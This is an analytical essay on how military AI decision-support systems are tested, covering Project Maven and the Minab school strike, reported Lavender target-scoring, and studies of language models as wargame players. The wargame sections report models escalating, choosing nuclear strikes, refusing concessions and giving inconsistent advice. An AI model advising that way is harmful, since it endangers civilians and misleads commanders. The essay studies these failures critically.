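Fusing data may mean only plotting them on one map, but a system can also combine them statistically. The public accounts don't reveal Maven's method, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose one in 100 buildings of a certain kind is a command post, which is odds of 1 to 99. A photograph shows antennas that are nine times as common on command posts as on other buildings, and analysts intercept a radio signal that is five times as likely to come from a command post. If the two clues are independent, the odds become

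(1/99) × 9 × 5 = 45/99

or a probability of 31 per cent. But if the second clue is really an old report that someone wrote after looking at the same photograph, it adds nothing, and the probability is only 8 per cent. Software that lacks a record of where its data came from could count the same evidence twice.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the remaining steps as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised them. Soldiers identify and locate possible targets, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, and assign each one to a unit that can fire. The software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in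 satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. The software sent a message to a rocket launcher only after they did.

People therefore intervene when an analyst confirms a detection and again when a commander approves a strike. The analyst's check may be shrinking. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the mapping agency that ran Maven, said that by June 2026 it would start sending commands intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". If analysts no longer check such reports before they go out, the recipients will have to.

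Maven also contains a language model, software that generates text, so that users can question the system in ordinary words. In April 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. Newsmax reports that the arrangement was ending after Anthropic demanded that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens. It lists Google, OpenAI and xAI as candidates to supply a replacement. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Neither report mentions a test of the rankings or the legal drafts.

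Maven is now part of all US military commands, according to The Wire China, and SoylentNews reports that it has more than 20,000 users. The Pentagon planned to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of September 2026.

### What the tests of Maven measured

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Newer models may do much better, though Military Times still gave 60 per cent as the Defense Department's figure in March 2026.

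A detection rate is incomplete without a count of false alarms. Software that finds 60 of 100 tanks has a detection rate of 60%, whether it also mistakenly flags 10 trucks or 10,000.

A detector that is less accurate than people can still be useful if it searches much more ground. Suppose 1,000 images contain 200 evenly spread tanks, and analysts have time to search only 100 images. If they recognise 84 per cent of the tanks in those images, they would find about 17. Software that searches all 1,000 images and flags 60 per cent of the tanks would give them 120 to check, and at the same 84 per cent rate they would recognise about 101. But if the software also flags 50 other objects for every tank it flags, the analysts would have 6,120 objects to check and might get through only a fraction of them.

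The corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with basic simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, so soldiers could quickly try each set of changes. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that was famous for its efficiency and supported by more than 2,000 staff.

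This is a large saving in staff, but the study doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate. It was written to explain how the army developed the software, not to evaluate it, and the corps's commander judged progress by targeting efficiency. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C" in 2024 and said officials would welcome anything better, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

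Army leaders hoped Maven would let a firing unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work equally, with one person per decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not guarantee control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

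### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that one person had handled twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had in six months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Taken literally, that is 1,300 to 2,600 times as many targets per person per week. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and in the remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, he did not say how many of the targets were correct.

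On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted structures in 2018.

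The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited more than two dozen current and former US officials. They said an American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed a combination of old intelligence, rushed targeting, cuts to civilian-protection staff and excessive reliance on AI. Several newspapers have repeated these findings, but all rely on Bloomberg's mostly unnamed sources.

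Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence, an apparent case of automation bias.

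This evidence does not establish that Maven caused the error. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that the software malfunctioned or independently chose the school. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and for identifying gaps in it. Former officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame because they had fed the system outdated data. As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report, and an official said the investigation was continuing.

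A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The newspaper's account mentions no finding about the software.

If Maven received only the main database's entry, it could not have detected the conflict with the 2019 note. More recent satellite images might have exposed the mistake, but the officials who prepared the target reportedly used images about seven years old. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Evaluating these tools would require data on how many bad records they missed and how many good ones they flagged.

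### Lavender, according to six Israeli officers

The main account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces most of it. In the investigation, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets in Gaza. The Guardian's article on Lavender, which Ednews reposted, drew on the same six interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the officers' claims.

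The officers said that Lavender used mass surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features set them apart. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

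War can make such features less informative. Suppose that in peacetime 20 per cent of militants and 2 per cent of other people change both phone and address within a few months. Making both changes then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If fighting drives most families from their homes and the figure rises to 60 per cent for both groups, the feature no longer helps distinguish militants from other people. A model trained on peacetime data would still raise the scores of everyone who made both changes.

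People chose Lavender's training data and set the score at which someone became a potential target. One source who had worked with the developers said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which would make the software more likely to flag civilians. A senior officer, "B.", said on days with too few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

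Other programs then tracked the marked people and alerted officers when a target entered his family home. The officers said their only check on a suspected junior militant's identity was to make sure he was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said this check took him about 20 seconds. An officer still had to consider the expected civilian deaths, but two sources said that early in the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 for each junior target.

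### The Israeli military's denial

The military gave its own description in a statement to the Guardian, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The two accounts conflict on nearly every point that matters for testing:

| Question | The officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people for likely membership of an armed group | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
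| Does AI identify militants? | Yes | No, the military uses no such system |
| Does it produce a target list? | In effect, yes, from about two weeks into the war | No, it doesn't list confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| What do analysts check? | For junior targets, only that the person is male | Whether each target meets the legal definitions, in an independent examination |
| How do officers weigh civilian deaths? | Against a fixed limit for junior targets | In an individual assessment for each target |

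+972 also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the military's claim that it uses no AI to identify terrorist operatives. However, +972 doesn't quote him naming Lavender, and he was describing how the tool was used in 2021. Like the military, he also stressed that people made the final decisions.

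Both sides could be partly right if the military's directives required an independent examination that officers skipped in practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

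### What 90 per cent accuracy means

The officers described one test of Lavender. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen each person. The military has not confirmed this test, and +972 doesn't give the exact sample size or the checkers' criteria.

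If the figure is right, ten per cent of the flagged people were not members, or 3,700 in a list of 37,000. With 270 correct in a sample of 300, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 86 to 93 per cent, which would mean between about 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names on the full list. These estimates assume that the rest of the list resembled the sample.

Checking that a target was male would have removed few of the errors. If 20 of the 100 wrong flags were women, removing them would leave 80 wrong flags among 980 people, or about 8 per cent. B. said a common mistake was to flag a man using a phone that a Hamas member had given him, which a check for a male voice would not catch.

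"Affiliated with Hamas" may also be a broader category than "lawful target". If 30 of the 270 people counted as correct held only civilian jobs in the Hamas government, 240 of the 300, or 80 per cent, would be combatants. The accuracy figure also doesn't cover the relatives and neighbours whom a strike kills along with a correctly identified militant.

The 90 per cent applies only to people whom Lavender had already flagged. A system that gave the right answer for 90 per cent of everyone it examined would be far worse. Suppose such a system examines a million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants. It correctly flags 27,000 militants but also wrongly flags ten per cent of the other 970,000 people, or 97,000. Nearly four in five of the people it flags are therefore not militants. For 90 per cent of its flags to be correct, a system that flagged the same 27,000 militants could wrongly flag no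 more than 3,000 people, so it would have to clear 99.7 per cent of the non-militants.

### How the threshold and rarity change the errors

If militants make up a share π of the population, and the system flags a share s of the militants and a share f of everyone else, the proportion of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − π) / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

The threshold determines both s and f. A lower one catches more militants and more innocent people, and the second number can grow much faster because there are so many more innocent people to flag. With invented values for s and f and the same million adults, the results might be:

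| Threshold score | Militants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 485 | 4% |
| 80 | 18,000 | 1,940 | 10% |
| 70 | 22,500 | 9,700 | 30% |
| 60 | 25,500 | 38,800 | 60% |

A check at a threshold of 80 would find the system 90 per cent accurate. If commanders then asked for more targets and officers lowered the threshold to 70, the list would gain 4,500 militants and 7,760 other people, so 63 per cent of the new names would be wrong. The earlier check would not have covered any of those names. If B.'s account of the changing threshold is accurate, the army needed a new sample each time it lowered the threshold, ideally drawn only from the people just added.

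The error rate also depends on how rare militants are, even if the software and threshold stay the same. At the threshold of 80, the imaginary system flags 60 per cent of militants and 0.2 per cent of other people. If only 10,000 of the million adults were militants, a quarter of its flags would be wrong. With 3,000, more than half would be. This could happen if officers applied the system to a district with few fighters, or kept using it after most fighters had died or fled. The same arithmetic applies to Maven when it searches for a few missile launchers among thousands of lorries.

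### Why strikes make poor test data

Both systems have reportedly contributed to thousands of targets, but their use in war does not reliably test them, because a strike often destroys the evidence of whether the target was correct. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, then commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, called Ukraine "our laboratory" for Maven, according to Nordot, but an explosion can bury the documents, phones and bodies that would show who was in a building. One of +972's sources said that Israel destroyed a high-rise in Rafah to kill a Hamas commander and killed dozens of civilians, yet it was unclear whether the commander had died.

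Damage assessment photographs can show that a missile hit its assigned building, but not whether the database identified that building correctly. At Minab the missiles apparently went where their operators sent them. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the attack, told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on the coordinates the crew had received. If analysts had recorded only whether the missiles hit their targets, they could have counted the strike on the school as a success.

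The force that carries out a strike usually controls the evidence and has reasons to believe it chose the right target. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander ordered an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a training record, the detection could count as a hidden threat that Maven found or as a civilian car that it flagged by mistake.

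The Israeli military says that commanders judge whether a strike is proportionate by what they know beforehand, not by its results. This is a fair legal standard, since nobody can act on information they don't have, but testing the software requires examining the results afterward.

Suppose a force strikes 600 recommended targets, 120 of which are civilian. Journalists and relatives prove 30 of these mistakes, and the force records every other strike as correct. Its files then show 95 per cent accuracy, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If developers retrain the software on those files, it will learn from 90 civilian targets labelled as military. The Minab strike drew the attention of reporters, lawmakers and UN investigators, but a strike on an ordinary house may not be investigated by anyone outside the force.

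Civilian deaths can rise or fall after a system is introduced for reasons other than the system itself. Shabibi's investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. Strikes and civilian deaths both rose afterwards, but Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed. The increase therefore doesn't show that the software made each decision worse.

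Targets that nobody strikes leave even less evidence. If 40 of the 400 recommendations that analysts reject are real enemy positions, the analysts may never find out, because they have little reason to go back and check. Objects that the software never flags don't appear on the list at all. Matviyuk said that automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets his drones look for because they are camouflaged. He can estimate that share only because people found some of the hidden targets another way.

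## Language models as wargame players and military planners

Maven's language model reportedly ranked targets, but most of the public evidence about how language models handle military decisions comes from wargames, simulated conflicts in which players make choices and rules or a referee determines the results. Studies from 2024 used models that developers have since replaced. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and confirmed some, but not all, of the earlier findings.

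### How a language model plays a wargame

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To have one play a wargame, researchers write a prompt that describes the crisis, the player's role and forces, and the available actions. The model replies with a choice and often a short explanation. A program passes the choice to a simulator, or to a second language model that acts as referee and describes the consequences. In a longer game, the researchers add those consequences to the next prompt and the model chooses again.

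The same prompt can produce different replies, because the software picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a candidate has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's next word has a 60 per cent chance of being "wait" and a 40 per cent chance of being "attack". At a temperature of 0.2, the chance of "wait" rises to 88 per cent, and at zero the model always picks it. Researchers often use a temperature of 1, so a single reply is only one of several the model might have given.

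### COA-GPT plans a river crossing

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planning tool they built at the US Army Research Laboratory. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit. The mission was to cross a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The model commanded 16 units against 17. It gave each unit one order at the start, either to fight its way to a location or to attack a particular enemy, and the unit followed that order for the whole battle.

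A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across the river. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4 per cent lower than a human expert's over 15 plays of the mission. It scored higher than earlier reinforcement learning agents, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds.

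However, the best version had human help. After seeing a first draft, a person told the model to send both its aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and then to split most of the ground force between the two enemy artillery units. Every plan received the same advice, so people may have supplied much of the winning tactic. The 50 simulations per version also amount to little more than five independent results, because StarCraft II plays out almost the same way each time from the same plan.

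COA-GPT lost more units than the human or the other agents, probably because it could not change its orders during the battle. The scoring partly hid this weakness, since a unit that crossed the river and destroyed one enemy before being destroyed itself still earned a net 10 points. The enemy's ground units also held fixed positions, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan written before the battle would go out of date much sooner against an enemy that moved in response.

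### Eight simulated countries

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, studied how models behave over a longer crisis. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, with GPT-3.5 as referee. The countries had different histories and sometimes conflicting goals, and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games per model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

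They scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. In the neutral scenario, the results were:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions per game | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
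| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 at the start of the game to 26 at the end. No model de-escalated significantly, and all built up their armed forces. Scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern they could use to predict these jumps.

The score can mislead as a measure of danger because it adds up the points for all of a country's actions. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions as Llama 2 Chat and scored more than twice as high, but none of its actions were violent, while Llama 2 Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. Anyone choosing a military adviser would care more about a rare nuclear attack than about frequent posturing.

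GPT-4 Base, unlike GPT-4, had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." It would not be sensible to deploy GPT-4 Base as an adviser, but the contrast between the two models suggests that the further training made a large difference.

Rivera and colleagues did not have people play the same wargame. They note that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but people given these conflicting goals might also have escalated.

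### Comparing models with experts who disagree

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared national-security experts with language models in a wargame. The 214 experts formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the teams planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis, with each model simulating a whole team's discussion. The final comparison used 80 games per model.

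The researchers compared how often the models and the experts chose each of the game's 21 actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models could still differ from the experts on these actions. If half the human teams chose an action, a model could choose it about 18 percentage points more or less often before a standard test on samples of this size would detect the gap.

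Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It fired even more often when the researchers included the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The simulated discussions were also unrealistic. The players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. A military staff would have learned little from these models about how a more aggressive rival government might react.

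Even a perfect match with the experts would not show that a model's advice was good, because the researchers designed the game to have no best action. A program that ignores the crisis can also match the experts better than they match one another. Suppose 60 per cent of expert teams hold fire and 40 per cent shoot. Two randomly chosen teams will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a program that always recommends holding fire will agree with 60 per cent of the teams.

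A second program that recommends holding fire at random 60 per cent of the time would match the experts' frequencies exactly. Such agreement can show that a model imitates a group of experts, which is useful for simulating them. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, even when the experts are unanimous, because they can all be wrong. Every published forecast of American losses before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, was too high.

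### Asking the same question twice

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested whether five models give similar advice when asked more than once, as a commander would expect. The models advised on a modified version of the Taiwan crisis, writing their answers freely instead of choosing from a list.

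The researchers compared answers with a score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated any score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. At a temperature of 1, each of the five models answered the same prompt in ways that differed by more than this.

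The researchers then wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and set the temperature to zero. The advice still varied, but much less than when they repeated one prompt at a temperature of 1. For most of the models they compared, rewording caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2. Shrivastava and colleagues say in their abstract that equivalent rewordings can cause more variation than random sampling, but their detailed results support that only for very low temperatures.

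The score also doesn't give more weight to important differences than to trivial ones. Two GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, which suggests little overlap, even though both proposed going to the United Nations, talking to the other side and strengthening the same naval task force. One also recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer, while the other would have let crews use flares and sound cannons against the militia, a difference that could decide whether the crisis grew worse.

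### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both models assessed their opponent and predicted its next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

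Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may include some games without a nuclear strike, because he counted every action that scored 450 or more on a scale that ended at 1,000, and a threat of strategic nuclear attack scored 850. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would therefore lose territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but the rules for winning did not include civilian deaths. The models' refusal to concede may show only that they understood how to win.

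GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. A player with an even chance in each game would lose four in a row about one time in 16, so the win rates alone prove little. The rise in its median peak escalation level per game, from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, is stronger evidence of a change. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, but only because the game's random accidents turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack.

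Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and put different countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

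Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which a sensible adviser would take into account, rather than bias.

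GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and its results seem to conflict. It crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games. The results differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. His games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Payne's scoring and his inclusion of threats may account for much of the remaining difference.

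### Which earlier findings held

Newer models are still inconsistent. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

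Evidence that models generally escalate is more mixed than it looked in 2024. Payne's results resemble those of Rivera and colleagues, but in the 2026 benchmark Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers. A model's behaviour on one subject is also a weak predictor of its behaviour on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

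Small changes in wording seem to matter less than other changes to the scenario. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by at most about 8 percentage points, much less than the difference in that share between North Korea and the United States.

Newer models may be influenced more by the character they are playing. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and Gemini's explanations of its choices referred to this reputation. But Payne did not run the same games without the descriptions, so he can't show how much they changed Gemini's decisions.

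### Why a game is weak evidence about a crisis

Human experts in a wargame know that nobody will die, so even a model that predicted their choices perfectly might not predict what they would do in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but the countries were named after colours, so a model could easily have recognised that it was in a game. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If so, they could be more dangerous as advisers than they appear when compared with people playing a wargame.

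A model may also recognise the history behind a scenario. Payne based his two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the benchmark's scenarios draw on published research and records of past crises. A model that recommends a naval blockade in a thinly disguised Cuban Missile Crisis may be reproducing Kennedy's decision. Researchers could check this by changing a fact that should alter the advice, such as whether the missiles have already arrived, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

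Payne argues that his Cold War setting did not determine the results, because models with the same instructions behaved very differently. This is a fair reply to the claim that they were simply repeating history, but the setting could still have made all of them more aggressive. Testing this would require running the same game with a different background. Rivera and colleagues suggest a broader cause, which is that scholars of international relations have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but they did not test this idea. The benchmark's scenarios and the models' answers are public, so future models may be trained on both.

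### Cheap runs, neglected options and quick critiques

Even a model that can't be trusted to make decisions may help people prepare to make them. Lamparth and colleagues point out that human wargames are expensive and infrequent, while models could play enough games to explore many more scenarios and ways of deterring an enemy. But playing thousands of games would only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to do, which might still differ from what a government would do.

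To use models in place of human players, researchers would need to show that the models respond to changes in a scenario as people do. The Taiwan game provides some evidence. The experts changed their choices when China became more aggressive, but not significantly when the new weapon was less accurate or its crew had less training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training. The test would be stronger if researchers published the models' predictions before any people played the game.

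Models might also suggest options that a staff has overlooked. A staff needs only one good idea, and can easily reject the bad ones if it has time to check them. The 2026 benchmark offers limited support for this use. In a follow-up test, the researchers let the models reject the listed options and propose their own, and the models did so in 40 of 136 answers. Most of these proposals combined listed options or added conditions to them. The researchers had asked the models for a recommendation rather than a new idea, so the models might do better with different instructions. Testers could have a staff list its options first, then ask experts which of the model's additions were both new and practical.

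Criticising a plan is easier to test, because testers can plant known faults in it, such as an aircraft without enough fuel to return. They can count how many faults the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Inconsistency between runs could be useful. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a fault on each run, and the runs are independent, at least one of five runs will detect it about 97 per cent of the time. But repeated runs won't reveal a fault that the model never recognises, and they will produce more false alarms for staff to check.

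## How a decision-support system can be tested before use

The most detailed American rules for testing military AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational tests of AI but excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, until test procedures for them mature. The manual applies to image recognition of the kind Maven uses, but it would not apply to Falco, COA-GPT or the language model inside Maven.

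### What the rules require

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Its definition of AI includes software that makes recommendations, so it covers systems that advise an officer as well as those that fire weapons. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that contains no examples from the training data, and must not share it with the developers. The set has to include unfamiliar inputs and allow for faulty ones. Testers also have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do and can react when it behaves unexpectedly.

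The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate. A programme could follow every procedure in it and still test too little to support its claims.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advisory. Manuals set out what a programme must do and guidebooks explain how, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. In the guidebook, the department concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that ALPHA's developers proposed. Generative AI is left to later editions. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (August 2026) that Pentagon policy still had not caught up with how much the reliability of generative models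 varies from task to task.

DoD Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, is the best-known American policy on military autonomy, but it applies only to weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may point out targets to an operator who decides which to attack. A target recommender wired into a missile battery could count as part of such a weapon. A separate tool that drafts plans for a headquarters probably would not, even if officers accepted nearly everything it proposed. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires testers to satisfy the directive only "when applicable", which leaves the boundary unclear.

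Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. The directive applies to AI across the ministry, including software that only advises, which avoids arguments over whether a planning aid is part of a weapon. It also makes senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. Testers still have to decide what counts as a failure for each tool and how many trials to run.

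### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law, and slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order reduced the staff from 94 to 46. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that the budget was cut by 80 per cent.

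The Pentagon later restored some of the posts. DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before, although GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop. GAO asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee programmes outside the largest category. This matters for AI decision support because a planning tool costs far less than a fighter and may never enter that category.

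The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy also required the department to adopt frontier models (the most capable ones available) within 30 days of their release. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapon programmes, but many details of DoD Manual 5000.101 are departmental policy, which the board could presumably waive.

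President Trump confirmed this direction on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and two intelligence bodies 120 days, or until 3 October, to develop standard methods for testing national-security AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. But Kane and Chaudhry object that it didn't assign the assurance work to an office or direct any money to it.

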